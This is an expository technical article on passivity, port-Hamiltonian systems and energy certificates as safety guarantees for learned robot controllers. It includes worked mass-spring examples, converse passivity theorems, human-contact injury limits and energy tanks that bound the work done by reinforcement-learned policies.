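# Passivity and energy certificates as safety guarantees for learned control systems

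## The passivity inequality and what it guarantees

Passivity is a property of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to some law. A passive system can store energy, pass it on or lose it as heat, but it cannot create any. Its energy at any later moment is at most its initial energy plus the energy supplied from outside. Springs, flywheels and circuits of resistors, capacitors and coils are all passive. *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (Borja and Ortega, 2026) notes that the idea began in electrical circuit theory. Control engineers later extended it to machines in general.

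A controller is a device or program that reads a machine's sensors and commands its motors. Engineers used to derive controllers, and the models behind them, by hand from physics. Many now contain a learned component, which is a model, controller or energy function whose parameters engineers fitted to data or found by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). A neural network that behaved well in a thousand trials may still command a violent motion in the next, and it has too many weights to inspect. Passivity is attractive here because it is an inequality that engineers can sometimes prove for every input at once, without knowing what the network will do. An energy certificate is an energy function together with a proof or check that the inequality holds for a stated system.

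Jan C. Willems developed the idea into a general theory of "dissipative systems" in a two-part article in 1972. In *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007), he says that he built on earlier work by Brockett, Kalman, Yacubovich and Popov. Port-Hamiltonian systems, whose equations of motion have the energy balance built in, are chiefly associated with Arjan van der Schaft. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Theory* (van der Schaft and Jeltsema, 2014) is a book-length introduction.

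### Storage, ports and supplied power

Let x be the state of a system, the list of numbers that determines its future once the inputs are known. For a mass on a spring, x holds the position and the momentum. The system exchanges energy with its surroundings through a port, which pairs an input u with an output y so that the product yᵀu is the power flowing in. Force and velocity make such a pair, as do voltage and current. The velocity must be measured at the point where the force acts and in the direction of the force. Force multiplied by position, or by the velocity of some other part of the machine, is not power, and a proof that uses the wrong pair concerns a quantity with no physical meaning.

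A storage function H assigns to each state a number that plays the role of stored energy, and it has a lower bound. The system is passive if some storage function satisfies

H(x(t)) − H(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)ᵀu(s) ds.

The left side is the change in stored energy, and the right side is the energy supplied through the port. Any gap between them is dissipation, energy lost inside the system to friction or its equivalent. *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) requires the inequality to hold for every starting state, every admissible input and every later time, so a certificate, unlike a test report, is not limited to the cases that were tried.

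In this form the inequality is hard to use, since checking it seems to require solving the equations of motion for all possible inputs. If H is differentiable there is a way round. Dividing by the elapsed time and letting it shrink to zero gives the differential form

dH/dt ≤ yᵀu,

where dH/dt is the gradient ∇H(x) multiplied by the rate of change ẋ that the equations of motion prescribe. Both sides now depend only on the current state and input. As Borja (2026), in *Passivity-Based Nonlinear Control*, points out, nobody has to compute a trajectory. What remains is an algebraic inequality over all x and u, and integrating it recovers the first form.

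### Why the storage function needs a lower bound

Suppose H never falls below some value H_min. Rearranging the inequality bounds the energy that anyone can draw out through the port:

−∫₀ᵗ yᵀu ds ≤ H(x(0)) − H(x(t)) ≤ H(x(0)) − H_min.

The right-hand end is a fixed number that depends only on the starting state. Without the lower bound on stored energy, there is no such limit on the energy that can be extracted, even though the inequality itself may still hold. For example, an imaginary spring with a stiffness of −1 N/m has a "stored energy" of −½q², where q is the extension. The rate of change of this quantity equals the power supplied to the spring, so the inequality holds with equality. But the spring pushes outward harder the further it extends. It has delivered 50 J by the time it has extended 10 m and 5,000 J by 100 m, and the total grows without limit as it extends further.

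Systems that satisfy the inequality with an H of this kind are called cyclo-passive, because the net energy supplied over any cycle that returns the state to its starting point cannot be negative. Willems's examples of the wider class include a planet orbiting the sun, whose stored energy has no lower bound. He reserves "dissipative" for systems with a non-negative storage function, because otherwise one cannot conclude that the extractable supply is finite. Requiring H ≥ 0 is equivalent to requiring that H have some lower bound, since adding a constant to H leaves the inequality unchanged.

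Conversely, every passive system has a storage function. Van der Schaft defines the available storage of a state as the most energy that any input, applied for any length of time, can extract from it, and proves that a system is passive exactly when this quantity is finite everywhere. The available storage is then itself a storage function, and it is the smallest one if each is shifted so that its lowest value is zero. Passivity is therefore a property of how much energy can be extracted through the port, and a storage function H is evidence of that property. There are usually many valid choices of H, and any weighted average of two of them is also valid, but an engineer needs to find only one. If a particular candidate fails, the system may still be passive, which matters when a learning algorithm generates the candidates.

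### The port-Hamiltonian form

For a general nonlinear system, finding H is the hard part. The port-Hamiltonian form removes the search by building H into the equations:

ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)]∇H(x) + g(x)u

y = g(x)ᵀ∇H(x)

Here J is skew-symmetric, meaning Jᵀ = −J, and R is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀRz ≥ 0 for every vector z. The matrix g describes how the input enters. It appears again, transposed, in the output, which is what makes u and y a proper power pair. The energy balance takes a few lines. By the chain rule (which needs an extra term when random noise drives the state),

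dH/dt = ∇Hᵀẋ

= ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇Hᵀg u.

The first term is a single number, so it equals its own transpose. Transposing it gives ∇HᵀJᵀ∇H, which is −∇HᵀJ∇H because J is skew-symmetric. A number equal to its own negative is zero, and J drops out. In the last term, ∇Hᵀg is the transpose of gᵀ∇H, which is yᵀ. What is left is

dH/dt = yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H ≤ yᵀu,

and the inequality follows because the subtracted term can never be negative. J moves energy around inside the system and R can only take it out. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, call the accumulated loss a passivity margin: the more energy the system has dissipated, the more room there is before the inequality could fail.

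The argument does not depend on the shape of H, the size of R or how J varies with the state. This later attracted people who train neural networks, because the proof holds whatever values training gives those functions, provided J stays skew-symmetric and R positive semidefinite. Van der Schaft (2017) states in *Port-Hamiltonian Systems* that the form alone makes a system cyclo-passive, and that the system is passive if H is also bounded from below, which the algebra does not guarantee.

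The port-Hamiltonian form is also somewhat less general than passivity. Any linear passive system with a positive definite quadratic storage function can be put in this form by splitting a matrix into its symmetric and skew-symmetric parts, but some nonlinear passive systems cannot. Van der Schaft's counterexample has two states, with ẋ₁ = x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u, output y = x₁²x₂ and storage function H = ½x₁²x₂². The time derivative of H is exactly yu, so the system is passive and dissipates no energy, yet no smooth skew-symmetric J reproduces its equations.

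In the same example, with no input and both states starting at 1, H stays at ½ forever while x₁ grows exponentially and passes 22,000 within ten time units. A bound on energy limits the state only if all low-energy states lie within a bounded region. In mechanical systems, an energy bound usually limits speeds, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Whether it also limits positions depends on the potential energy.

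### A mass, a spring and a damper

Take a mass of 2 kg on a spring of stiffness 50 N/m, with a damper that resists motion with 4 N for each metre per second. The state is the extension q and the momentum p = 2v, where v is the velocity. An outside force F is the input and v is the output. The stored energy is kinetic plus elastic:

H = p²/(2·2) + ½·50·q² = v² + 25q².

Its gradient with respect to (q, p) is (50q, v). In port-Hamiltonian form J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), R has a single non-zero entry, the damping coefficient 4 in the momentum row, and g feeds F into the momentum equation. Multiplying out gives q̇ = v and ṗ = −50q − 4v + F, which is Newton's second law. J accounts for the exchange between the two stores: the spring gains energy at the rate 50qv and the mass loses it at the same rate. The balance is

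dH/dt = Fv − 4v².

If the mass is pulled out to 0.2 m and released from rest, H starts at 25 × 0.04 = 1 J. With no outside force, H cannot rise, so v² ≤ 1 and the speed never exceeds 1 m/s. If someone pushes on the mass and supplies a net 1 J by some later time, H is at most 2 J at that time and the speed is at most √2 ≈ 1.41 m/s.

Solving the equations exactly for the undisturbed release gives a peak speed of about 0.76 m/s, roughly a quarter below the 1 m/s bound. But the calculation of the bound never used the damping coefficient, so the bound holds for any damper that only removes energy, including one that sticks or changes with temperature. Van der Schaft's version of the example has Coulomb friction, a force of constant size that opposes the motion, and the inequality still holds.

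The damper also doesn't prevent someone from recovering the stored joule. If they let the mass back slowly by hand, at 0.02 m/s over ten seconds, the damper dissipates only 0.016 J and nearly all the rest comes out through the port. A passive machine can still deliver all its stored energy to whatever it touches, so the certificate permits a large impact if H is large at the start.

Passivity also puts no limit on the energy supplied. Suppose a motor applies the force F = 6v, always pushing in the direction of motion. Then dH/dt = 6v² − 4v² = 2v², which never exceeds the supplied power 6v², so the inequality holds. The swing still grows by about 65% each second, because the motor keeps adding energy while the mass, spring and damper remain passive. Any speed limit derived from passivity therefore depends on the energy supplied, which must be accounted for separately.

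### Stability, and joining systems together

When the input is zero, the inequality becomes dH/dt ≤ 0. If H has a strict minimum at some state x*, then x* is a stable equilibrium, meaning that a system that starts close enough to x* stays close. This is because, everywhere on the surface of a small sphere around x*, H exceeds H(x*) by at least some fixed amount. A trajectory that starts inside the sphere, at a point where H exceeds H(x*) by less than that amount, would have to gain energy to cross the surface, so it stays inside. A function used in this way is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who introduced the method in 1892. Willems presents storage functions as an extension of Lyapunov functions to systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

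A stable system stays near equilibrium but may never come to rest there. Without the damper, for example, the mass would swing between −0.2 m and 0.2 m forever. Proving convergence also requires showing that the system cannot remain anywhere that dissipation is zero, except at equilibrium. With the damper, dissipation is zero only when v = 0, and a mass that is momentarily still on a stretched spring starts moving again at once, so the energy drains away until the mass sits at q = 0. If a machine has too little friction, designers add damping through the controller. Borja and Ortega describe the standard method, damping injection, in which the controller applies u = −Ky with K positive definite and so removes energy whenever the output is non-zero.

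The result that makes passivity useful for building things concerns connections. Take two passive systems with storage functions H₁ and H₂, so that

dH₁/dt ≤ y₁ᵀu₁ and dH₂/dt ≤ y₂ᵀu₂.

Connect them in feedback, so that the second receives the output of the first, u₂ = y₁, and the first receives the negative of the second's output plus an external input w, u₁ = w − y₂. Adding the two inequalities gives

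d(H₁ + H₂)/dt ≤ y₁ᵀw − y₁ᵀy₂ + y₂ᵀy₁ = y₁ᵀw.

The middle terms cancel because whatever power leaves one system enters the other. H₁ + H₂ has a lower bound because each term has one, so the joined system is passive at the port (w, y₁). The proof does not depend on how complicated either system is. Van der Schaft proves the result for any number of systems and any connection that creates no power.

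If the second system is a controller, the theorem becomes a design rule that a passive controller joined to a passive machine gives a system that is passive towards everything else the machine touches. The case for requiring robots to be passive starts from this rule, because robots come into contact with objects their designers know little about. The rule does not cover the motor with F = 6v, because that motor is not passive when treated as a controller. It delivers 6v² of power for as long as the mass moves, and no initial store of energy limits the total.

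The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because a surplus of passivity in one part can make up for a shortage in another. If the motor is weakened to F = 3v and an external force w also acts, the energy balance becomes dH/dt = wv + 3v² − 4v² = wv − v². The motor is still active, but the combination is passive because the damper removes more energy than the motor adds.

### What a certificate is about

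Each proof above concerns a set of equations. In a learned control system, those equations may describe the real machine, a model of it, the controller, or the closed loop that the controller and machine form by acting on each other. Papers in this field prove theorems about the model, the controller, and the closed loop but, strictly speaking, not about the real machine.

People want the real machine to be safe, but it has no equations until someone proposes them. Willems noticed a similar difficulty in his own theory. Engineers often use dissipativity to show that a system stays stable when one part of it is uncertain, but the classical definition needs a state description of that part, which he thought it "very awkward" to assume. He then gave a definition based only on the supply, which requires that along every possible trajectory, the energy extracted from a given moment onwards has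 a finite bound. Power at a port can be measured, but an experimenter records a limited number of trajectories, each of limited length, so measurements alone still can't prove that a machine meets this definition.

Passivity is easier to establish for a model than for a real machine. If the model has port-Hamiltonian form and its H has a lower bound, it is passive and no further check is needed. How far this carries over to the machine depends on model error, the difference between the true and modelled dynamics. Suppose the spring in the example is twice as stiff as modelled, 100 N/m instead of 50. At 0.2 m it holds 2 J, and on release the mass reaches about 1.15 m/s. The machine and the model are both passive, but the speed limit of 1 m/s, correctly derived from the model, does not hold for the machine.

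The controller's equations are the only ones the designer can know exactly, because the designer wrote or trained them. A proof that the controller is passive does not depend on any model of the machine, but alone it shows little about how the machine will move. That requires the interconnection theorem, which also has premises about the machine and its connection to the controller.

A passivity proof for the closed loop may rely on the plant's damping or on the controller being passive by itself, and the difference matters if the plant changes. The certificate for the loop with F = 3v is valid, but it relies on the damper's coefficient being more than 3 N·s/m. If wear has reduced the real coefficient to 2 N·s/m, the balance becomes dH/dt = wv + v² and the loop gains energy from its own motion. A controller with F = −3v is passive by itself, so the loop would stay passive with a damper of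 any strength, or with none.

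## A robot in contact with an unknown environment

Designers of a robot arm rarely have equations for the objects it will touch. Contact couples the object's motion to the arm's, and a stability proof for the arm alone does not cover the combined system. Hogan's MIT lecture notes, *Interaction Stability*, give a simple example. A motor positions a mass m attached to a spring of stiffness k and a damper b. The controller uses integral action, which increases the motor's force for as long as a position error persists, at a rate G for each metre of error. Alone, the machine is stable if bk > mG. If it picks up an object of mass mₑ, the condition becomes bk > (m + mₑ)G, so for any gain G, a heavy enough object makes the machine unstable. With m = 2 kg, k = 50 N/m, b = 4 N·s/m and G = 50 N/(m·s), the machine is stable alone but unstable with any object heavier than 2 kg. The object has no source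 of energy, so the energy of the growing oscillation must come from the motor.

### The control port and the environment port

At a robot's control port, the actuators apply torques τ to joints that turn at velocities q̇. At its environment port, an outside object applies a force F to a point of the robot that moves at velocity ẋ. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) treats the uncontrolled arm as passive at both ports, which gives the energy balance

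dH/dt ≤ τᵀq̇ + Fᵀẋ,

where H is the arm's mechanical energy. This does not yet restrict the controlled robot, because the controller can send any amount of power through the first term, and the battery or the mains will provide it.

The requirement that many roboticists adopt concerns the robot as the object meets it, with the controller connected. There must be a storage function Hᵣ for arm and controller together, possibly including virtual energy that exists only in the controller's software, such that

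dHᵣ/dt ≤ Fᵀẋ.

The right-hand side no longer contains actuator power, so the robot can deliver no more net energy than it has stored. If the object is passive too, the interconnection theorem applies and the contact cannot generate unlimited energy. Roboticists call this contact stability. Furniture, tools and loose objects are passive, and *Robot Impedance Control and Passivity Analysis with Inner Torque and Velocity Feedback* (2014) assumes that most of the terrain a walking robot steps on is too.

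The argument so far is only that passivity is sufficient. The stronger claim, which Califano and colleagues call "passivity as must", is that it is also necessary. Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, proved a version of this claim for linear systems with one input and one output. Stramigioli (2015), in *Energy-Aware Robotics*, extended the idea to nonlinear robots.

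### The converse theorems

Khong and van der Schaft (2018) give the most precise statement in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*. They measure the size of a signal v over all time by ‖v‖² = ∫₀^∞ v(t)ᵀv(t) dt. Let e be an external force on the robot and y the robot's velocity at the environment port. The coupled system has finite gain if ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖e‖ for some fixed number γ, so a finite disturbance produces a finite response.

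Finite gain demands slightly more of the robot than passivity. A robot is output strictly passive if, starting from rest with no stored energy, it satisfies

∫₀ᵀ yᵀu dt ≥ ε ∫₀ᵀ yᵀy dt

for some ε > 0, every input force u and every time T. In other words it must absorb energy whenever it moves, by at least a fixed multiple of its squared velocity. A mass with a damper of coefficient d satisfies this with ε = d. A mass without a damper is passive but not output strictly passive, and if it touches a frictionless spring, a small force in rhythm with the natural frequency builds up the swing without limit.

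The theorem assumes that the robot's output does not depend on future inputs, that the robot turns any input of finite size into an output of finite size, and that the robot is the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a linear passive part that may vary with time. For such a robot, a single γ bounds the gain from e to y for every bounded passive environment, including nonlinear ones, if and only if the robot is output strictly passive.

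Khong and van der Schaft also prove two variants in which a second external signal enters at the environment's input. If the environment may be any bounded passive system, the robot must be strictly passive, which means it also absorbs at least a fixed multiple of the squared force. Most mechanical systems cannot meet this condition, because their velocity does not respond instantly to a force. If the environment must be output strictly passive, the robot again needs to be only output strictly passive.

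The main proof is short once the loop is written out. The environment receives the velocity y and pushes back with a force z, so the robot feels u = e − z. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the integral of aᵀb over all time. A passive environment cannot return more energy than it received, hence ⟨y, e − u⟩ ≥ 0. Stability against all passive environments then becomes an implication between two quadratic inequalities:

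whenever ⟨y, e − u⟩ ≥ 0, it follows that ‖y‖² ≤ γ²‖e‖².

A result called the S-procedure lossless theorem turns the implication into one inequality. It guarantees a number μ ≥ 0 such that

‖y‖² − γ²‖e‖² + μ⟨y, e − u⟩ ≤ 0

for every choice of u and e. Setting e = 0 leaves ‖y‖² ≤ μ⟨y, u⟩, which is output strict passivity with ε = 1/μ. (A preliminary step counts the robot's time-varying passive part as part of the environment, so that the argument only has to deal with the time-invariant part.)

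The restriction to linear robots matters for learned controllers because a neural network is usually nonlinear. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017), an earlier conference version, stated the results for every bounded time-invariant system. But the journal version's S-procedure theorem applies to signals that form a vector space, where the sum of two possible motions is also a possible motion. Nonlinear robots do not have this property, and the journal version leaves them out.

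In *Energy in Robotics*, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017) set out in full a different argument for nonlinear robots. They reason that if the robot is not passive, some pattern of forces ū(t) extracts unlimited energy from it. They then construct a passive object that applies this pattern. The object is a single energy store, ½x², connected to the robot through a variable transmission n(t). The transmission makes x change at n(t) times the robot's velocity and pushes back on the robot with the force n(t)x. The power entering the store always equals the power leaving the robot, so the object is lossless for any n(t). If the store starts with enough energy that x never reaches zero, choosing n(t) = ū(t)/x(t) makes the force exactly ū(t), and the stored energy grows without limit.

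If a robot is not passive, then for every amount of energy K, some force pattern extracts more than K from it, but no single pattern need work for every K. Khong and van der Schaft describe the nonlinear result in this weaker form, with a separate environment for each K, and say that it demonstrates "some sort of instability". They add that a full version for nonlinear state equations seems non-trivial. For a robot with a neural network in the loop, the proof that passivity is sufficient is therefore solid, but the proof that it is necessary establishes only the weaker form.

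### A robot that fails only against stiff objects

A small example shows the theorem at work. Suppose the robot's response at the environment port, from force to velocity, is

Y(s) = (1 − s)/(s + 1)².

Here s is the Laplace variable. Substituting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the size and timing of the response to a force that oscillates at ω radians per second. Both poles, the values of s where the denominator is zero, are at −1, so in free air any disturbance dies away.

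For a stable linear system, passivity at the port is equivalent to the real part of Y(jω) being non-negative at every frequency. The reason is that an oscillating force of amplitude F₀ feeds an average power of ½F₀² Re Y(jω) into the robot. In this case

Re Y(jω) = (1 − 3ω²)/(1 + ω²)²,

which is negative for every ω above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 rad/s. The worst frequency is about 1.29 rad/s, where the real part is −0.56. A force of amplitude 1 N at that frequency draws about 0.28 W out of the robot for as long as it continues, and no finite store could cover that.

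Now let the robot press against a spring of stiffness k, in N/m. The spring's force is k/s times the velocity, and the coupled system is stable if every root of 1 + Y(s)k/s = 0 has a negative real part. Multiplying out gives the characteristic polynomial

s³ + 2s² + (1 − k)s + k.

By the Routh–Hurwitz test for cubics, all the roots have negative real parts when the coefficients are positive and 2(1 − k) > k, that is, when k < 2/3. At k = 2/3 the system oscillates steadily at 1/√3 rad/s, the frequency at which the robot stops absorbing energy and starts supplying it. At k = 1 the oscillation grows by a factor of about 2.6 every 9.4-second cycle.

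The same numbers illustrate the idea behind Colgate and Hogan's proof. A passive linear system can delay or advance an oscillation by at most 90 degrees. Above 1/√3 rad/s, this robot's velocity lags the force by more than 90 degrees, and a spring adds another 90. The reaction force can then return in step with the motion and reinforce it, if the spring is stiff enough to make that force as large as the original. For any robot that is not passive, some passive object can reinforce its motion in this way at some frequency.

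But the robot needs to be passive only because it must be stable against every passive environment. Although it is not passive, it is stable against springs softer than 2/3 N/m. If its designer had known that it would touch only such springs, requiring passivity would have been unnecessarily restrictive.

### The dispute over the requirement

Defenders of the passivity requirement usually concede that the worst environment may be artificial. Folkertsma and Stramigioli say in a footnote that the system in their proof "might not be encountered in practice", since it has to replay a force pattern designed for one particular robot. Hogan's example is the better defence, because the object that destabilises his machine is a heavy weight. Whether ordinary objects are dangerous therefore depends on the robot. An engineer who knows something about the environment, such as the range of stiffness of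 a human limb, can check stability over that range instead of requiring passivity. This allows a more responsive controller, but the guarantee no longer holds if the robot meets anything outside the range.

Another objection is that environments can be active, as when a person or another robot pushes. The theorems partly cover this, because the external force e can represent a deliberate push. If ε = 4 N·s/m, the gain from e to the robot's velocity is at most 1/4, whatever passive object the robot is touching. A push that depends on the robot's own motion is harder to handle, because such feedback can supply energy for as long as the motion lasts.

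Dissipation provides a margin here, just as the damper made up for the weak motor in the mass-and-spring example. Suppose the robot satisfies dHᵣ/dt ≤ Fv − εv², where v is its velocity at the contact, and that over any period the environment delivers at most E₀ + a∫v² dt. Adding the two gives

Hᵣ(t) ≤ Hᵣ(0) + E₀ − (ε − a)∫v² dt,

so the robot's energy stays bounded as long as a is no larger than ε. Khong and van der Schaft mention this trade and leave a converse theorem for environments with limited activity to future work. The weak spot is a. Nobody can derive it from the robot's equations, and a determined person can exceed any value that the designer assumed. More damping raises the margin, but it also makes the robot slower and heavier to move.

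Califano and colleagues object that some tasks need a continuous supply of energy, which damping cannot provide. A walking robot loses energy at every step and must replace it, so a long enough walk uses more energy than any initial store holds. They propose keeping passivity as a local rule and adding a supervisor, a higher-level program that grants the robot more energy as the task requires. Between grants, the robot can gain energy only from the environment, so its energy can never exceed the initial store plus the grants plus whatever the environment supplied. This bound is useful, but Califano and colleagues acknowledge that it is not passivity. The designer has to justify the size and timing of each grant separately for each task.

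They also observe that the requirement is unrelated to how well the robot does its job. A controller designed for every possible object is unlikely to be the best one for opening a particular door, and many control engineers outside this tradition do not consider passivity necessary. Together, the theorems and the objections support making the requirement conditional. If a robot must remain stable against any passive object, it has to be passive, with the gap already described for nonlinear robots. If its designers can credibly limit what it will touch, they may trade some of that generality for performance.

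### Passivity and injury

Stability is also sometimes confused with safety. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) cites the destabilising-environment theorem as the reason engineers often consider passivity necessary for safety. Califano and colleagues reject this inference, arguing that safety has no general mathematical definition and depends on the task, the machine and the hazard. A robot whose motors can exert only a fraction of a newton could vibrate unstably against a table without hurting anyone. Califano and colleagues also describe circular designs, in which a safety routine overrides a passive controller and destroys its passivity. The designers then make the routine passive again by adding an energy tank, a virtual store that supplies the energy for the actuators' work. Califano and colleagues question why a control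 action that is already safe needs to be made passive.

The opposite inference, that a passive robot is safe, is worse. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, calls equating passivity with safety a frequent misconception. The passivity inequality limits how much energy an arm can release but not how fast. An arm that stores 1 J may release it over ten seconds, at an average power of 0.1 W, or in a hundredth of a second, at 100 W.

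The review uses the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, to determine how much energy is too much. ISO kept the contact limits unchanged in its 2025 standard for industrial robot systems. The limits are based largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults to measure how hard they could press before pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice as much force as for longer contact, except on the face and skull.

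Turning a force limit into a speed limit takes a model of the collision. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v₀, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v₀/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is

ΔK = ½ · m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v₀².

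A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k), so keeping the force below F_max means keeping ΔK below F_max²/(2k). The highest permissible speed is then

v_max = (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

This calculation covers only the compression phase, so the result is the same whether or not the robot bounces off afterwards. In the review's example, a 3 kg robot hits a 1 kg body part at 1 m/s with 1.5 J of kinetic energy, of which 0.375 J goes into the tissue. If a wall or table holds the body part in place, all 1.5 J goes into the tissue. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for leaving this clamped case out of its collision model, and recommend keeping the robot's entire kinetic energy below the tissue limit wherever clamping is possible.

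The table gives speed limits computed for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, without a tool or payload. The first two columns use the arm's effective mass in each posture and direction, averaged over many of them. The last column uses ISO's simpler fixed estimate, half the moving mass plus the payload, which comes to about 5.5 kg. The values for clamped contact were calculated from the percentage reductions in the review.

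| Body region | Free to recoil (m/s) | Possibly clamped (m/s) | Possibly clamped, ISO mass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The possibility of clamping reduces the permitted speed most for contact with hands, because a light body part normally avoids much of the impact by moving away. A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to observe the face limit everywhere. In the most cautious case this limit is about 0.10 m/s, which is 5% of the speed the robot could otherwise use for contact with a hand. The fixed ISO estimate of the robot's effective mass is usually cautious, but in some postures the true effective mass is larger, and the estimate then permits too high a speed.

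A 5.5 kg robot moving at 0.10 m/s has about 0.03 J of kinetic energy. The passive mass and spring in the earlier example, released from 0.2 m, reaches about 0.58 J, roughly 20 times as much. A certificate of passivity would be correct for that machine, but it would not indicate the danger to a person whose face was in its path.

An energy limit is not sufficient by itself either, because the force also depends on stiffness. One joule produces a force of about 140 N in a spring of 10,000 N/m and about 450 N in one of 100,000 N/m. Pressure matters as well. The review contrasts a needle with a foam ball, which can deliver the same energy with very different results. If the limit is a pressure, the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 cm² to 2 cm² doubles the speed. A speed limit that is correct for a rounded arm can therefore be too high when the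 arm carries a sharp tool.

Some researchers have tried using the energy at which tissue fails instead of force and pressure. Figures for that energy come mostly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. They vary less between people than reports of pain do, but they describe severe injury and provide little information about mild harm. Zanella and colleagues accept pain thresholds as the more cautious criterion, assuming that pressure too low to hurt will not injure.

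Power needs its own limit, because a robot can stay within its energy bound and still move suddenly and dangerously. Head-injury researchers have proposed criteria based on the rate of energy transfer, and robot designers have begun to restrict power by adding damping or limiting the flow out of an energy tank. All these limits were developed for collisions. When a person and a robot carry a load together for an hour, the risk is strain from prolonged or repeated loading. The review finds that existing standards do not address this risk.

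## A reinforcement-learned policy behind an energy tank

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into commands. Training rewards the policy for completing a task, but a policy that completes it may still feed energy into whatever the robot touches. One remedy is to restrict the controller to passive behaviour from the start. Another is an energy tank, which leaves the policy unrestricted but limits the total work the motors can do. The tank is a number in the controller's memory that starts at a chosen energy budget in joules. The controller subtracts the motors' work from this number and disconnects the policy when it reaches zero.

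Califano and colleagues trace the method to a 2006 paper by Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi on remotely operated robots. Engineers have since used it in surgical robots, rehabilitation machines and drones that push against structures.

### How the tank makes any command passive

The tank has a single state xₜ and stores the energy V = ½xₜ². Let w be the torque that the policy requests and q̇ the joint velocities. The controller links the tank to the robot with two equations:

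τ = (w/xₜ) · xₜ = w

ẋₜ = −(w/xₜ)ᵀq̇

In the first equation the xₜ cancels, so the motors apply exactly the torque that the policy requested. The reason for writing it this way is that the same ratio w/xₜ appears in the second equation with its sign reversed, as in a gearbox with a variable ratio. Folkertsma and Stramigioli used the same device to build their worst-case object. The energy in the tank then changes at the rate

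dV/dt = xₜẋₜ = −wᵀq̇,

which is minus the mechanical power of the motors. The energy balance of the uncontrolled arm is still dH/dt ≤ wᵀq̇ + Fᵀẋ. Adding the two lines gives

d(H + V)/dt ≤ Fᵀẋ.

This is passivity at the environment port, with H + V as the storage function. The requested torque w has cancelled out, so the proof holds however w is generated, whether by a trained network, an untrained one or at random. The proof requires no model of the object and no values for the arm's masses or friction, but H must be bounded below, the motors' work must be accurately accounted for, and the tank must not be empty.

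Without a tank, the motor with F = 6v from the mass-and-spring example makes the swing grow without limit. Now suppose the motor has a tank of 3 J and the mass starts with 1 J. The motor draws power 6v² from the tank, of which the damper removes 4v² and the remaining 2v² goes into the mass and spring. When the tank is empty, the mass and spring have gained 1 J and the damper has turned the other 2 J into heat. The motor then stops, and the speed never exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41 m/s. The certificate doesn't take the damper's strength into account, so it only guarantees that the mass and spring hold at most 4 J and that the speed stays at or below 2 m/s.

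### The empty tank

As xₜ approaches zero, the ratio w/xₜ grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. The controller therefore sets w to zero once V falls below a small threshold ε, leaving the uncontrolled arm, which is passive. Califano and colleagues describe a version that still lets commands through below the threshold if they would return energy to the tank. An abrupt cut-off can also make the command switch rapidly on and off, so some designs reduce the command gradually.

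It is tempting to avoid the cut-off by choosing a different energy function. In 2018, Zheng, Yuan and Huang proposed T = e^(xₜ), which is positive for every finite xₜ, so the controller never divides by zero. Califano and colleagues show that this fails with a simple example. A constant force F̄ accelerates a mass m from rest, and the tank starts with 1 J. The speed after time t is F̄t/m, and the mass has gained kinetic energy F̄²t²/(2m), all of it from the tank. This leaves

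T(t) = 1 − F̄²t²/(2m),

which reaches zero at t = √(2m)/F̄. For a mass of 1 kg and a force of 1 N, that is about 1.41 s. The state xₜ is the logarithm of T, so it runs off to minus infinity at the same moment, and the equations have no solution afterwards.

The energy in the tank depends only on the work done, so it follows the same course whatever function the designer chooses. Changing the function relabels the empty state, so every version of the tank still needs a cut-off. Califano and colleagues call the apparent escape from depletion a "coordinate-based illusion". The exponential function also invalidates the stability argument, because the combined energy no longer has a minimum at the resting state.

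### A tank for a sampled policy

A policy runs on a computer, which reads the sensors, issues a command and holds it until the next reading. Zanella, Palli, Stramigioli and Califano worked out the tank for this case in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*. In step k the policy requests a torque w_k and the joints move from q_k to q_{k+1}. If the torque stays constant during the step, the motors' work is

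w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k),

however the velocity varied in between. Nobody has to integrate anything or to store xₜ. The controller keeps the energy level e_k and subtracts this product after each step.

The researchers then put a floor under the charge:

Δe = max(0, w_kᵀ(q_{k+1} − q_k)).

When the joints drive the motors, as in braking or lowering a load, the work is negative and the tank receives nothing. Many robots cannot recover this energy anyway. The tank's level can therefore only fall, and its initial budget limits the total positive work the policy can do in a run. Lifting a 1 kg object by half a metre uses about 4.9 J, and lowering it returns nothing to the tank, so a 50 J tank permits about ten lifts. The rule sums the work across the joints before applying the floor, so braking at one joint can still offset work at another within the same step.

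The proof follows the continuous one. Over one step, the arm's energy changes by the motors' work plus the environment's work, minus friction losses. The tank's energy falls by Δe, which is at least as large as the motors' work. The combined energy of the arm and tank therefore rises by no more than the environment supplied. This bound holds at the sampling instants for any policy.

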